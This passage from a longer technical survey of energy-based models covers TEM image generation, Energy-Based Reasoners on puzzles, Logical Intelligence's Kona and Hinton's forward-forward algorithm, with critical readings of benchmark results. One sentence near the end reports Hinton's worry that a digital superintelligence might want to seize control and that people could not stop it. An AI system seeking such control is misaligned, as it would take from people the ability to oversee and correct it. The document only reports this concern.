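which lowers the energy of the real picture and raises that of the false one. The squared terms stop the energies from drifting, since otherwise only their difference would matter. Boltzmann machines used the same two phases in 1985. Two further terms keep the results of the search varied and make the network's internal representations of real photographs resemble those of DINOv2.

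Lee and colleagues measured the results by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual score for image generators. A program passes 50,000 generated pictures and a large set of real ones through an older image classifier, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. It then compares the mean and spread of the two sets of lists. With a single number per picture, the formula would be

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

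If the real pictures had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6, the FID would be 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A lower score is better. Unrealistic pictures raise the score, and so do realistic pictures that are all alike.

Diffusion models usually get their best scores with guidance, which runs the network with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference. This doubles the cost of sampling and makes pictures more typical of their class but less varied. The diffusion models in the table each have 675 million parameters:

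| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL | 8.30 | 2.06 |
| SiT-XL, aligned with DINOv2 | 5.90 | 1.42 |
| TEM-XL | 3.82 | not reported |

Without guidance, TEM beats all three diffusion models, but they are not its strongest rivals. Gladstone, Ji and Du had reached 1.43 without guidance in July by adding their method to an existing image generator. At 512 by 512 pixels, TEM scored 8.24, compared with 12.03 for DiT-XL without guidance and 3.04 with it.

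The comparison without guidance also makes TEM look somewhat better than it is, because taking more search steps has much the same effect as guidance. TEM's FID was 7.63 with the 40 steps used in training and 3.82 with 60, but it rose to 4.72 with 80 as the pictures became less varied. DiT-XL with mild guidance produces pictures as realistic as the 60-step TEM's (both have a precision of 0.76), but it covers more of the variety of real pictures (a recall of 0.62, compared with 0.57) and has a better FID, 3.22. Most of TEM's test pictures came from searches that continued from earlier generated pictures, so the score does not measure how good a picture would be if every search began from noise.

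TEM's performance also depends heavily on DINOv2. In a smaller version with 122 million parameters, aligning TEM's representations with DINOv2's cut the FID from 42.8 to 19.9, so the energy function did not learn everything it needed from its own false examples.

Even so, the result shows that contrastive training can scale to large, varied collections of images. A model that needed ten false examples along each of 4,096 dimensions would require 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ in total, but TEM trained on about 12.8 million. The search finds points where the energy is too low, so training can raise the energy there and ignore most of the space. The compressed code, the class labels and the help from DINOv2 also made the task easier than LeCun's worst case. The experiment did not test whether contrastive training would work for a world model that predicts video.

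Training TEM took less than a quarter of the computation used to train DiT-XL, because it needed only 50,000 steps rather than seven million. Each training image required more computation, equivalent to about 95 forward passes compared with three for a diffusion model, and 80 of the 95 went into the search for a false example. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model in about six days on four graphics processors, but they still name the computation needed for the search as the main limitation. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026), published a month later, still describes the classical contrastive method as computationally demanding and unstable.

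A single explicit energy can be used in ways that a diffusion model does not directly allow. Energies can be added, so Lee and colleagues could combine "strawberry" and "petri dish" in one picture without retraining the model. A harder test was to place objects at given positions in a simple scene. The model succeeded in 96% of scenes with one object and 77% with two, but only 27% with three, compared with 86%, 60% and 26% for an older method of combining diffusion models.

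The energy can also be used to detect unfamiliar pictures. Lee and colleagues measured how often a picture from outside ImageNet got a higher energy than one from ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. The average over four collections was 72%, compared with 60% for DiT-XL's denoising error. The energy scored 90% on photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, but only 64% on photographs of places, where DiT-XL did slightly better.

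## Energy-Based Reasoners: solving puzzles by lowering an energy

Puzzles are a better test than text of whether an energy helps a model check and revise its answers, because a finished Sudoku can be checked as right or wrong, while a guess at the next word of a text cannot. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Energy-Based Transformer, ran this test with small networks they call Energy-Based Reasoners (EBRs).

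### Loops without a measure of progress

EBRs build on looped models, which apply one small network repeatedly to a hidden state. In a Sudoku, the state is a list of numbers for each cell. Each pass revises the lists, and a final read-out turns them into digits. The repetition greatly improves accuracy. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) report in *Equilibrium Reasoners* that an ordinary 64-layer network solved 2.6% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, while the looped Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solved 55%. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reached 87.4% with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 million parameters.

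TRM has a separate output trained to predict whether the current answer is right. This output helps decide when to stop, but it does not steer the updates, so a pass can make the state worse. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. On hard puzzles, its error usually stayed flat for many passes and then suddenly dropped to zero, or the state settled on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu call this guessing. They raised HRM's accuracy to 96.9%, mostly by giving it more guesses, for example on copies of the puzzle with the digits relabelled.

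Looped models can also lose a solution they have found. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, found that a version of TRM had overwritten 19.7% of its correct Sudoku solutions 36 updates after finding them. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, report that the hidden states of such models often oscillate or drift instead of settling.

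An energy can supply the missing measure. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, trained a network to score candidate answers to problems such as adding matrices, moved the answer down the slope of the score, and stopped the search when the score no longer changed. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, used ten energies in turn, from smooth to sharp, so that the search was less likely to get stuck early. Both methods search over the answer, whereas an EBR searches over a hidden state, as a looped model does.

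### One Sudoku from noise to answer

An EBR changes its hidden state z by the rule

z ← Π(z − α∇E(z; x))

where x is the puzzle. The part in brackets is the same downhill move that an Energy-Based Transformer makes, and Π rescales each cell's list of numbers to a fixed length, which keeps the state from growing without limit. A Sudoku goes through the following steps:

1. The program fills the state with random numbers, 256 for each of the 81 cells.
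2. The network reads the state together with the given digits and computes a number for each cell. The sum of the 81 numbers is the energy. Each cell's number depends on the other cells too, so the energy can reflect a clash between two of them.
3. The program adds a little noise to the state, computes the slope and moves the state against it.
4. After 21 steps, which make up one round, it measures the size of the slope. If this is below 0.2 the search stops. Otherwise another round begins, up to a limit of 64.
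5. The read-out turns each cell's list into a digit.
6. The program repeats the search from other random starts and keeps the answer with the lowest energy.

A search follows the slope to find an answer, and the energy is then used to compare answers. For example, the toy energy E = (z² − 1)² + 0.3z has two low points. A search that starts on the left ends near z = −1.04, with an energy of −0.31, and one that starts on the right ends near z = 0.96, with an energy of 0.29. Both searches stop because the slope is zero at both points, so only the difference in energy shows that the first answer is better.

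With the stopping rule, searches on Sudoku-Extreme ended after 5.6 rounds on average. This took less than a tenth of the computation of 64 rounds and did not lower the accuracy. A much looser threshold, 5 instead of 0.2, ended searches too early, and single-run accuracy fell from 99.4% to 74%.

### Training on solved puzzles

Each training example is a puzzle with its solution. The program runs a round of search, reads out the digits from each of the last seven states, and adjusts the weights to bring those digits closer to the solution. This requires computing the gradient of a gradient, as with the Energy-Based Transformer.

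A second term in the loss, the convergence loss, teaches the search to settle only on right answers. The program turns the relative change in the state per step, r, into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.25 − r)/0.05))

A state that changes by 10% per step scores 0.95, and one that changes by 40% scores 0.05. Training pushes p towards 1 if every digit is right and towards 0 if any is wrong. Without this term, single-run accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 99.0% to 45.3%. Replacing the term with a separate halting output like TRM's gave 92.4%.

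Chen and colleagues also removed the energy and let the network compute the next state directly, and accuracy fell to 60.1%. This drop overstates what the energy contributes, because they had designed the rest of the training around it. Li and colleagues' looped model, InfiLoop, has no energy and solved 97.9% of the same benchmark, although it has about four times as many parameters.

The last part of the method, exploration-based training, extends Explorative Modeling, which trains only on the best of several guesses. Exploration-based training runs two searches on each puzzle and trains on the better one in each round. Both searches continue after each round, so the one not chosen can be chosen later. This trains the energy on more of the states that a search might pass through.

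When a puzzle has several solutions, the program compares each search during training with the nearest valid solution. On an empty 4 × 4 chessboard, for example, four queens can be placed in two ways so that none attacks another: in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of successive rows, or in columns 3, 1, 4 and 2. If the training data gave only the first, training would steer a search heading for the second away from a right answer. The program also avoids reusing a solution until it has assigned three-quarters of them, since otherwise every search might end at the same one.

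On 8 × 8 boards, running two searches raised single-run accuracy from 65.4% to 72.2%, and matching to the nearest solution raised it to 100%. Matching still gave 90.7% accuracy when at most two solutions per puzzle were known. Exploration added only 0.4 points on Sudoku-Extreme, where each puzzle has one solution, and nothing on mazes.

### Results on four benchmarks

Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles, each expanded into 1,000 variants, and 422,786 test puzzles. In Maze-Hard the model has to find a shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze, and there are only 1,000 training mazes. In N-Queens it completes a partly filled chessboard, and in graph colouring it gives each point of a network one of three colours so that no two connected points match. The EBR has 1.8 million parameters for Sudoku and mazes and 7.1 million for the other two. Chen and colleagues compared it with other looped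 models:

| Test | Best rival in the comparison | EBR |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, one run | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, several runs | 99.8% (128 runs) | 99.9% (5 runs) |
| Maze-Hard, one run | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard, several runs | 86.9% (5 runs) | 88.3% (5 runs) |
| 10 × 10 N-Queens, valid boards in one run | 89.7% | 99.5% |
| 10 × 10 N-Queens, solutions found in 20 runs | 57.5% | 92.0% |
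| Colouring 10 points, rule violations over all test graphs, one run | 31.3 | 0 |
| Colouring 10 points, solutions found in 20 runs | 51.3% | 54.5% |

The claim of 345 times less computation concerns the second row, which compares the EBR with EqR, a model by Huang and colleagues. EqR ran 128 searches of 64 rounds each, using about 210 trillion arithmetic operations per puzzle, while the EBR ran eight searches and used 0.61 trillion. About a factor of 11 comes from stopping early, which EqR's full budget did not include. The remaining factor of about 32 comes mostly from needing far fewer searches. Both models use a lot of computation for a Sudoku, which a short conventional program can solve by trying digits and backtracking.

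The N-Queens result is the most impressive, because the earlier models were weakest at finding many different solutions. Some of the gap arises because the two teams counted differently. Under the rival's definition, the EBR's 92.0% would be 89.3%. On graph colouring, that definition makes a full score impossible, because 20 runs can find at most 20 solutions and many graphs have more. By a fairer count, the EBR found 85.3% of the solutions that 20 runs could have found.

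The EBR is not the best system on mazes. Li and colleagues list a 27-million-parameter looped model at 93.1%. In *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained to repair its own grids step by step reached 91.1% without using an energy function. The benchmark accepts only one labelled path per maze, even when others are equally short. The EBR found a shortest path, labelled or not, in 94.1% of mazes in a single run.

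Training took three to eight hours on one graphics processor. It needed 15% less computation than GRAM, another looped model, on Sudoku-Extreme, but 1.2 to 3.7 times as much on N-Queens and colouring.

### Low energy and wrong answers

On Sudoku-Extreme, searches that ended in a right answer reached lower energies than those that failed, and choosing the lowest-energy answer was almost as accurate as choosing with the answer key. Searching longer also raised single-run accuracy, from 92.0% after 8 rounds to 99.4% after 64, although training had used at most 4 rounds.

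But a wrong answer can have a low energy. Nothing in the training prevents this, because the loss depends on the digits and on whether the state settles, not on the value of the energy. In an early version of the maze model, the cells on the path made negative contributions to the energy. If each path cell adds −1, a detour of 121 cells gets a lower energy (−121) than a route of 111 cells (−111). Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every cell's contribution to be positive, after which path cells added more energy than open ones. They could do so because they knew that shorter paths are better.

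The risk is greater on unfamiliar problems. In 2024, Du and colleagues trained a model on Sudokus with 31 to 42 given digits. It solved 99.4% of similar puzzles, but only 62.1% of a harder set with 17 to 34 given digits. When it failed, the energy was sometimes lower for an invalid board than for the correct one. The EBR's Sudoku test puzzles are as hard as its training puzzles, so its results do not show whether its energy would be more reliable on harder ones.

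### Fixed rules and open questions

An EBR is not self-supervised, because it learns from solutions. Exact algorithms could supply the solutions for these tasks. A standard path-finding method reproduces every label in Maze-Hard, and the N-Queens data come from listing all the solutions. Even the thousandfold expansion of the Sudoku data relies on a person knowing the rules, which imply that swapping every 3 with every 7 gives another valid puzzle.

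Fixed rules also make it possible to build an energy from parts. In *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025), Oarga and Du trained an energy on one rule at a time, such as the rule that a row must hold exactly one queen. Adding up copies of that energy for all the rows, columns and diagonals gives an energy for a larger board than any in the training data.

Open-ended reasoning offers neither advantage. The convergence loss requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong, which isn't possible for a business plan or a disputed diagnosis. Nobody can list all the rules that a good answer must satisfy, and its length is not known in advance, whereas a Sudoku always has 81 cells. Mathematical proof is an intermediate case because its rules are fixed but a proof can be any length. Chen and colleagues name language and planning with world models as next steps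 but have not tried either.

### Kona

Logical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, is trying to sell energy-based reasoning. In January 2026 it announced Kona 1.0 and plans for pilot projects in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors. According to Business Today (2026), LeCun is the founding chair of its Technical Research Board, a role separate from his work at his own company, AMI Labs.

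Logical Intelligence says in *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) that Kona gives an energy to whole and partial chains of reasoning. Kona represents these chains as lists of numbers instead of words, which is meant to let it find a faulty step and change only that step. The same post mentions a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a test of formal mathematics, but Aleph earned that score, and Aleph is software that coordinates Kona, language models and other tools.

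The main public evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. According to Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in its first week, in 313 milliseconds on average. The language models it was compared with solved 2% overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The company had switched off the language models' ability to run code, since they could otherwise have written a solver.

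The comparison cannot support the company's conclusion that language models have a structural limit that more computation or more Sudokus cannot remove, because Kona had learned Sudoku and the language models had no special training on it. The language model that learned to repair its own grids is evidence against the conclusion.

The company also says that Kona learned the rules without seeing solved puzzles and, in a separate experiment, from solutions with half of the digits hidden. If so, Kona would be closer than the EBR to what LeCun proposes. Anyone can try the demonstration, but others cannot test the claim about how Kona learned, because the company's posts do not give its size, architecture or training data. Chen and colleagues have released their code.

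## Hinton's forward-forward algorithm

Training an Energy-Based Transformer or an Energy-Based Reasoner takes more backpropagation than training an ordinary network, because it requires the gradient of a gradient. In Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, by contrast, each layer learns only from its own score, called the goodness, so no error signal travels from one layer back to another. Hinton presented the method in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm: Some Preliminary Investigations* (2022). He tested it only on small problems and thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where power is not an issue.

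### Hinton's case against backpropagation

Hinton helped popularize backpropagation in 1986, but he doubts that the brain uses it. He sees no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error derivatives backwards or stores its activities for a later backward pass, according to TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022). In the visual system, the connections between areas form loops instead of mirroring the forward path. The brain also can't keep stopping to run a backward pass, because the eyes deliver a constant stream of images.

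Hinton's second reason is that backpropagation requires perfect knowledge of the forward pass. If a component with unknown behaviour sits between the second and third layers, backpropagation cannot train the second layer until someone has built a differentiable model of the component. Reinforcement learning does not need this model, but it is slow and unstable in networks with millions of weights.

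Cheap analogue hardware is full of components that engineers cannot model perfectly. An analogue chip can represent an activity as a voltage and a weight as a conductance. The current through each connection is then the product of the two, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the circuit computes the weighted sum directly. But no two analogue chips behave exactly alike. In practice, engineers convert the signals to digital form to compute the gradients, which uses up much of the energy saved. Ororbia and Mali (2023), in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, note that a method with only forward passes would not need the conversion.

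### Two forward passes

In the positive pass, the network receives a real example and each layer changes its weights to raise its goodness. In the negative pass, it receives a false example and each layer lowers its goodness. The goodness g is usually the sum of the squared activities in the layer. The layer turns it into a probability that the example is real by comparing it with a threshold θ:

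p(real) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − θ)))

A layer with activities 1, 2 and 0.5 has a goodness of 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25. With a threshold of 3, the goodness is 2.25 above the threshold, and the layer assigns the example a 0.90 probability of being real.

Each weight then changes by an amount that depends on three numbers, apart from the step size:

change = ± 2 × step size × error × activity of the unit × input on that connection

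The sign is plus for real data and minus for false data. The error is the probability that the layer gave to the wrong answer. With a step size of 0.1 and inputs of total length 1, a real example gives an error of 0.10, so every activity rises by about 2% and the goodness goes from 5.25 to 5.45. If the example is false, the error is 0.90, so every activity falls by 18% and the goodness drops to 3.52.

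A unit updates its weights using only its own activity, its inputs and the goodness of its layer. Ororbia and Mali point out that this is slightly less local than the classical Hebbian rule from neuroscience, which uses only the activities at the two ends of a connection. The update still requires far less information than backpropagation. Learning also works when there is an unknown component between two layers, because no gradient has to pass through it.

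### Normalisation and what the layers cannot learn together

Before passing the activities to the next layer, the program divides them by their length. In the example the length is √5.25 = 2.29, so the next layer receives 0.44, 0.87 and 0.22. The squared length is the goodness, so without this step the second layer could get a high score just from how active the first layer was, and would learn nothing new. Normalisation removes that information and leaves the relative sizes of the activities.

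It also helps all the layers learn at once. The update above changes all three activities in the same proportion, so for that example the next layer's input stays the same.

The drawback is that the layers are not trained to work together. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, whereas backpropagation fits one deep network. For example, a short diagonal stroke on its own is little evidence of whether a digit is real, but a higher layer might need it to tell a 4 from a 9. Backpropagation would train the first layer to preserve information about the stroke for this purpose, but the basic forward-forward algorithm would not.

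Small experiments suggest that the upper layers contribute less than hoped. In cybertronai's *Forward-Forward*, one of a set of small reproductions of Hinton's experiments, the first layer separated real digits from false ones with 94.7% accuracy, and the fourth with 91.0%. Yousefiramandi (2026), in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, trained a more elaborate network of eight blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one run, the first block alone correctly classified 87.0% of validation images, the same as all eight blocks together.

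In some versions of the algorithm, each block's loss also includes the goodness accumulated by earlier blocks. Yousefiramandi proved that later blocks then get a weak training signal on examples that earlier blocks have already separated. In a trained network, the signal had fallen to 1% or less of its normal strength. Restoring it made the deepest block up to 45 times better at separating right labels from wrong ones, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The later blocks were learning more, but most of it duplicated what the network could already do.

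### Three sources of negative data

What the network learns depends on the false examples, and Hinton tried several kinds. For training without labels, he made hybrid images from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. To make a mask of irregular patches, he blurred a random grid of black and white pixels several times, then set each pixel to 1 if it was above a half and 0 otherwise. The hybrid takes the pixels inside the patches from one digit, such as a 7, and the rest from another, such as a 3. The strokes look normal in any small area, but the whole is not a digit, so a layer has to learn about shapes that extend over larger areas to detect the fake. After this training, a simple classifier learns to predict the label from the activities of the frozen network.

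If the training images are labelled, the program can write each label into its image. *Using the Forward-Forward Algorithm for Image Classification* (Mukherjee, 2023) gives code for this. The first ten pixels of an MNIST image are always black, so the program can light one of them to show the digit. A 7 labelled 7 is a positive example, and a 7 labelled 3 is a negative one. Because only the label differs, features unrelated to the label do not help tell the two apart. To classify a new image, the program tries all ten labels, adds up the goodness of the layers for each, and chooses the label with the highest total.

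The network can also supply its own false examples. In one experiment, it quickly estimated the probability of each label, then drew a wrong label at random in proportion to those probabilities, so a sloppily written 4 would be paired with a 9 more often than with a 0. Hinton also wanted networks that generate whole false examples, as Boltzmann machines do, because a brain has no outside source of hybrid images.

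### Agreement between signals from above and below

Hinton's recurrent version lets higher layers influence lower ones. It treats an image as a video in which nothing moves. At each time step, a layer's activities depend on the normalised activities of the layers above and below it at the previous step. The image stays fixed at the bottom of the network and the label at the top. Training raises the goodness of every layer when the label is right and lowers it when the label is wrong.

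The goodness now measures agreement between the two signals. Suppose a layer has two units and the signal from below is (2, 0). If the signal from above is also (2, 0), the activities are (4, 0) and the goodness is 16. If the signal from above is (0, 2), the activities are (2, 2) and the goodness is 8. The signals are equally strong in both cases, but in the second they activate different units.

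With a real video, this would be close to LeCun's idea of checking a prediction for consistency. The signal from above would be based on slightly older frames and a wider part of the picture, so it would have to predict the signal from below. High goodness would mean the prediction was correct. Hinton also considered the reverse, training the layers to have low activity for real data. The signal from above would then be trained to cancel the signal from below, leaving the prediction error, much as in predictive coding, a theory of the brain.

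But the experiments used still images. The network could only check whether a label fitted a picture, and it did not predict future events. Hinton's negative data does guard against collapse, because the two signals have to disagree on false examples.

Ororbia and Mali added a second circuit that learns to predict each layer's activities from the layer above. The circuit can reconstruct digits and generate new, slightly blurred ones. They suggest using it to produce negative data, but their experiments still used wrong labels for this.

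### Error rates beside backpropagation's

These are the errors on test images, with backpropagation on comparable networks:

| Experiment | Forward-forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hybrid images, labels only for the final classifier | 1.37% | about 1.4% |
| MNIST, labels written into the image | 1.36% | about 1.4% |
| MNIST, recurrent network, as repeated by Ororbia and Mali | 1.32% | 1.30% |
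| CIFAR-10, two or three hidden layers | 41–46% | 37–39% |

The methods are almost equally accurate on MNIST. The test set has 10,000 images, so Ororbia and Mali's gap of 0.02 points amounts to two digits. Forward-forward learning was slower, and the network with labels needed 60 passes through the training data, compared with about 20 for backpropagation. In the experiment without labels, Hinton reduced the error to 1.16% by connecting each unit to only part of the layer below. With labels, and with training images shifted by up to two pixels, the error fell to 0.64% after 500 passes, about the same as for a convolutional network trained with backpropagation.

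MNIST is too easy to show much, however. Ororbia and Mali left the hidden layers of one network at their random starting weights, trained only the output layer, and got an error of 3.07%. cybertronai's reproduction with hybrid images did worse, at 5.21%, but it used half as many units per layer as Hinton's network and trained for fewer passes over the data. In their poster *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Scholz, Das and Yang found that the method's performance dropped sharply with small changes to the optimiser's settings, and that plain gradient descent never converged.

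CIFAR-10 is a harder test because its images show objects on cluttered backgrounds. Hinton used networks in which each unit sees a patch of the layer below but no two units share weights. The best forward-forward result, an error of 41%, came from trying every label, and a faster single pass did worse. *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* (2022) describes a different local rule that, on a network of the same size, reached an error of about 37% with feedback and about 52% without it. This again suggests that the layers need information from one another.

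A gap of a few points between two poor results is also weak evidence of how the methods compare on a good architecture. Yousefiramandi trained an ordinary convolutional network, whose units share weights across the image, with both methods. Backpropagation classified 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and a simple forward-forward method 30%. On a network designed for forward-forward learning, a later version of the method reached 89%, though the two methods did not train with the same image distortions. So the algorithm can do much better than it did in 2022, but not by simply replacing backpropagation in an existing network.

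### Wake and sleep

Hinton hoped the two passes could happen at different times. A brain might then process real data while awake and learn from its own false data while asleep. During the day it could take in a continuous stream of images without storing activities or stopping for a second pass.

The experiment on this trained a network on 248 strings of 100 characters from Aesop's Fables to predict each character from those before it. A real window of ten characters served as a positive example. For negative examples, the network either replaced the last character of a window with its own prediction or continued a string by itself for 90 characters. The second kind needs no real data after the opening, so the network could generate it offline, in a phase analogous to sleep.

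In an early draft, Hinton reported that the network could train for a long time on real text and then for a long time on text it had generated, with very little loss in performance. He later withdrew this claim because he could not replicate the result and suspected a bug. With the sum of squares as goodness, he found that long separate phases worked only with a very low learning rate and extremely high momentum (which averages each update with many earlier ones). He called the separation of the phases probably the most important open question about the algorithm as a model of the brain.

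cybertronai repeated the character experiment without long separate phases, on a network a quarter as wide as Hinton's. It predicted 53% of characters correctly when it changed only the last character of each window, and 34% when it generated the false strings itself, which means errors of 47% and 66%. Always guessing a space would be right 20% of the time. These figures come from the same strings that the network had trained on, and there was no network trained with backpropagation for comparison.

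Lică and Dinucu-Jianu (2023), in *Sleep Deprivation in the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, tested the separation on MNIST. They alternated between a number of batches of real data and the same number of batches of false data, with 512 images in each batch:

| Batches in each phase | Accuracy, wrong labels | Accuracy, hybrid images |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | 97.7% | 96% |
| 1 | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | 63% | 78% |
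| 16 | 35% | 74% |
| 32 | 11% | 49% |
| 128 | 9% | 11% |

Guessing would score about 10%. A waking phase of 128 batches, only slightly longer than one pass through MNIST, was enough to stop the network from learning. A likely reason is that training on real data only pushes the goodness up. A layer can do this by becoming more active for every input, including false examples, and a long phase gives it time to do so.

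Hinton suggested that leaving out the negative phase for a while might mimic severe sleep deprivation. Lică and Dinucu-Jianu tested this with hybrid images, and accuracy fell to 10% when the network got 16 batches of real data for each batch of false data. Datta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing the Effect of Sleep Deprivation in the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, raised this to 72% with a different activation function, new thresholds and a modified loss that they compare to caffeine. With 128 batches of real data for each batch of false data, they got 41%. Even 72% is far below the 96% that the algorithm reaches when it mixes the two kinds of data.

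### Goodness as an energy

The forward-forward algorithm trains contrastively, and its goodness is an energy with the sign reversed. Choosing the label with the highest total goodness is therefore the same as choosing the answer with the lowest energy, as in the 2006 tutorial by LeCun and his colleagues.

The two passes also correspond to the positive and negative phases of a Boltzmann machine, but a forward-forward layer computes its goodness in one step, without a Boltzmann machine's slow settling. The nearest equivalent to this goodness in a Boltzmann machine is the free energy, which accounts for every possible setting of the hidden units. *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) notes that a sum of squares takes less computation than the free energy and has simpler derivatives. A forward-forward layer also compares its score with a fixed threshold, so it avoids the sum over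 all possible inputs needed to turn an energy into a probability. As a result, it doesn't learn that probability and learns only to tell real data from the particular kind of false data it was given.

LeCun's objection to contrastive training therefore applies to Hinton's method too. Hybrid images work for digits because a person worked out which fakes would force the network to learn about shape, but the right fakes for a video of a kitchen are much less clear.

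Otherwise the two programmes have different aims. Hinton's algorithm is a rule for setting weights. Unlike LeCun's design, it includes no actions, planner or world model, and it searches only over a short list of labels. Parts of a world model could perhaps be trained with local scores, and a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC's, which samples actions and keeps the best, would not need to backpropagate gradients through the model. But a planner that follows the gradient of the energy would need the backward computation that Hinton wanted to avoid.

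### Mortal computation

Hinton's 2022 paper ends with a proposal about computers. A digital computer follows its instructions exactly, so the same program, or the same trained weights, can run on millions of machines. Hinton calls such software immortal because it survives when any one machine breaks. This exactness requires precisely made chips and a lot of power.

Hinton suggests giving up the ability to run the same weights on different hardware. If a learning procedure can adapt to the hardware it runs on, manufacturers could make chips cheaply, with connections that vary from one to the next, and the network on each chip could learn to use that chip's quirks. The weights would then be useful only on that chip and would be lost with it. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and thinks it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. To preserve what a network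 had learned, a new chip would have to be trained to give the same answers as the old one.

This explains why Hinton wanted an algorithm that works when nobody knows the details of the forward pass. The forward-forward algorithm is a candidate, but his experiments ran on conventional digital computers, and Ororbia and Mali write that the method would still have to be reformulated for analogue chips. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger raised a more basic objection in an interview with TechTalks. He argued that a procedure that runs on any unknown hardware is itself software separate from the hardware, the very separation Hinton questions. In animals, he said, genes build a great deal of information into the connections before any learning from experience begins, and there is no point at which the hardware is finished and the learning starts.

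### Hinton's later view of backpropagation

Within a year Hinton was stressing the advantages of immortal computers. In the talk abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) argues that thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. If one copy learns to raise a weight by 0.03 and another to lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01, and each has learned from data it never saw. Mortal computers cannot do this, because the same weight has a different effect on each chip. They have to teach one another, which the magazine Noema, summarising a lecture by Hinton, describes as slow and inefficient.

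Hinton also wrote that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. Analytics India Magazine quotes him saying he no longer believes that "if you make them more like brains, they'll get better". The brain's remaining advantage is that it uses much less power. He compared digital and biological computation again in the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in February 2024.

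The argument about copying is sound, since digital models do share weights in this way. It is harder to say whether backpropagation is a better learning procedure than whatever the brain uses. Hinton's evidence is that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, but they also train on far more text than a person could read, while people still learn many skills from much less practice. Still, the total learned may matter more than efficiency for his conclusion about AI, because a system that learns inefficiently from far more data can end up knowing more than any person.

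This leads Hinton to warn that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people. Like LeCun, he is somewhat reassured that they did not evolve, which should make them less prone to war. But he thinks people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control, and he considers how to make sure it never wants to do so the most urgent research question in AI.

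## Forward-forward learning on large image datasets

Hinton's algorithm nearly matched backpropagation on handwritten digits but trailed it on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Other researchers have since applied it to ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They changed its loss, normalisation and measure of goodness, and most also dropped the false examples.

### Three repairs from 2023

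Dooms, Tsang and Oramas (2023), in *The Trifecta*, traced the early failures to three parts of the algorithm. The original loss compares each goodness with a fixed threshold, and the choice of threshold had a large effect on accuracy. They replaced it with SymBa, a loss by Lee and Song that uses only the gap between a real example and its false counterpart:

loss = log(1 + exp(α(g_false − g_real)))

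where α is a constant that sets how heavily the loss penalises mistakes.

The second weakness was the normalisation, which removes the signal each layer produces to separate real inputs from false ones, so the next layer has to separate them again. Dooms and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fell as they added layers. They switched to batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across a batch of images and preserves part of that signal.

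The third was that no layer is trained to help the next one. They trained the layers in overlapping pairs, so that layer 2 learns sometimes to raise its own goodness on real examples and sometimes to help layer 3 do so. Together the changes gave about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59% for Hinton's best network, although part of the gain comes from using a convolutional network. Training in pairs also uses a little backpropagation, since an error signal crosses one layer boundary.

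### Adaptive spatial goodness encoding

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a further problem because Hinton's most accurate way of classifying an image tries every label in turn, which would take 1,000 passes per photograph. A variant called channel-wise competitive learning needs only one pass. A convolutional layer produces a stack of maps, called channels, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. The variant assigns a group of channels to each class and picks the class whose group is most active. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* points out that "forward-forward" is no longer an accurate name for this method, since it uses no false examples. But the number of channels has to grow with the number of classes, so at ten channels per class, every layer would need 10,000 channels for ImageNet.

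Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, removed this link between channels and classes. Each layer learns as follows:

1. The program divides every channel's map into patches and computes the mean squared activity in each patch. A layer with 256 channels and four patches per channel gets 1,024 goodness values instead of one.
2. It multiplies these values by a fixed random matrix, which gives one score per class.
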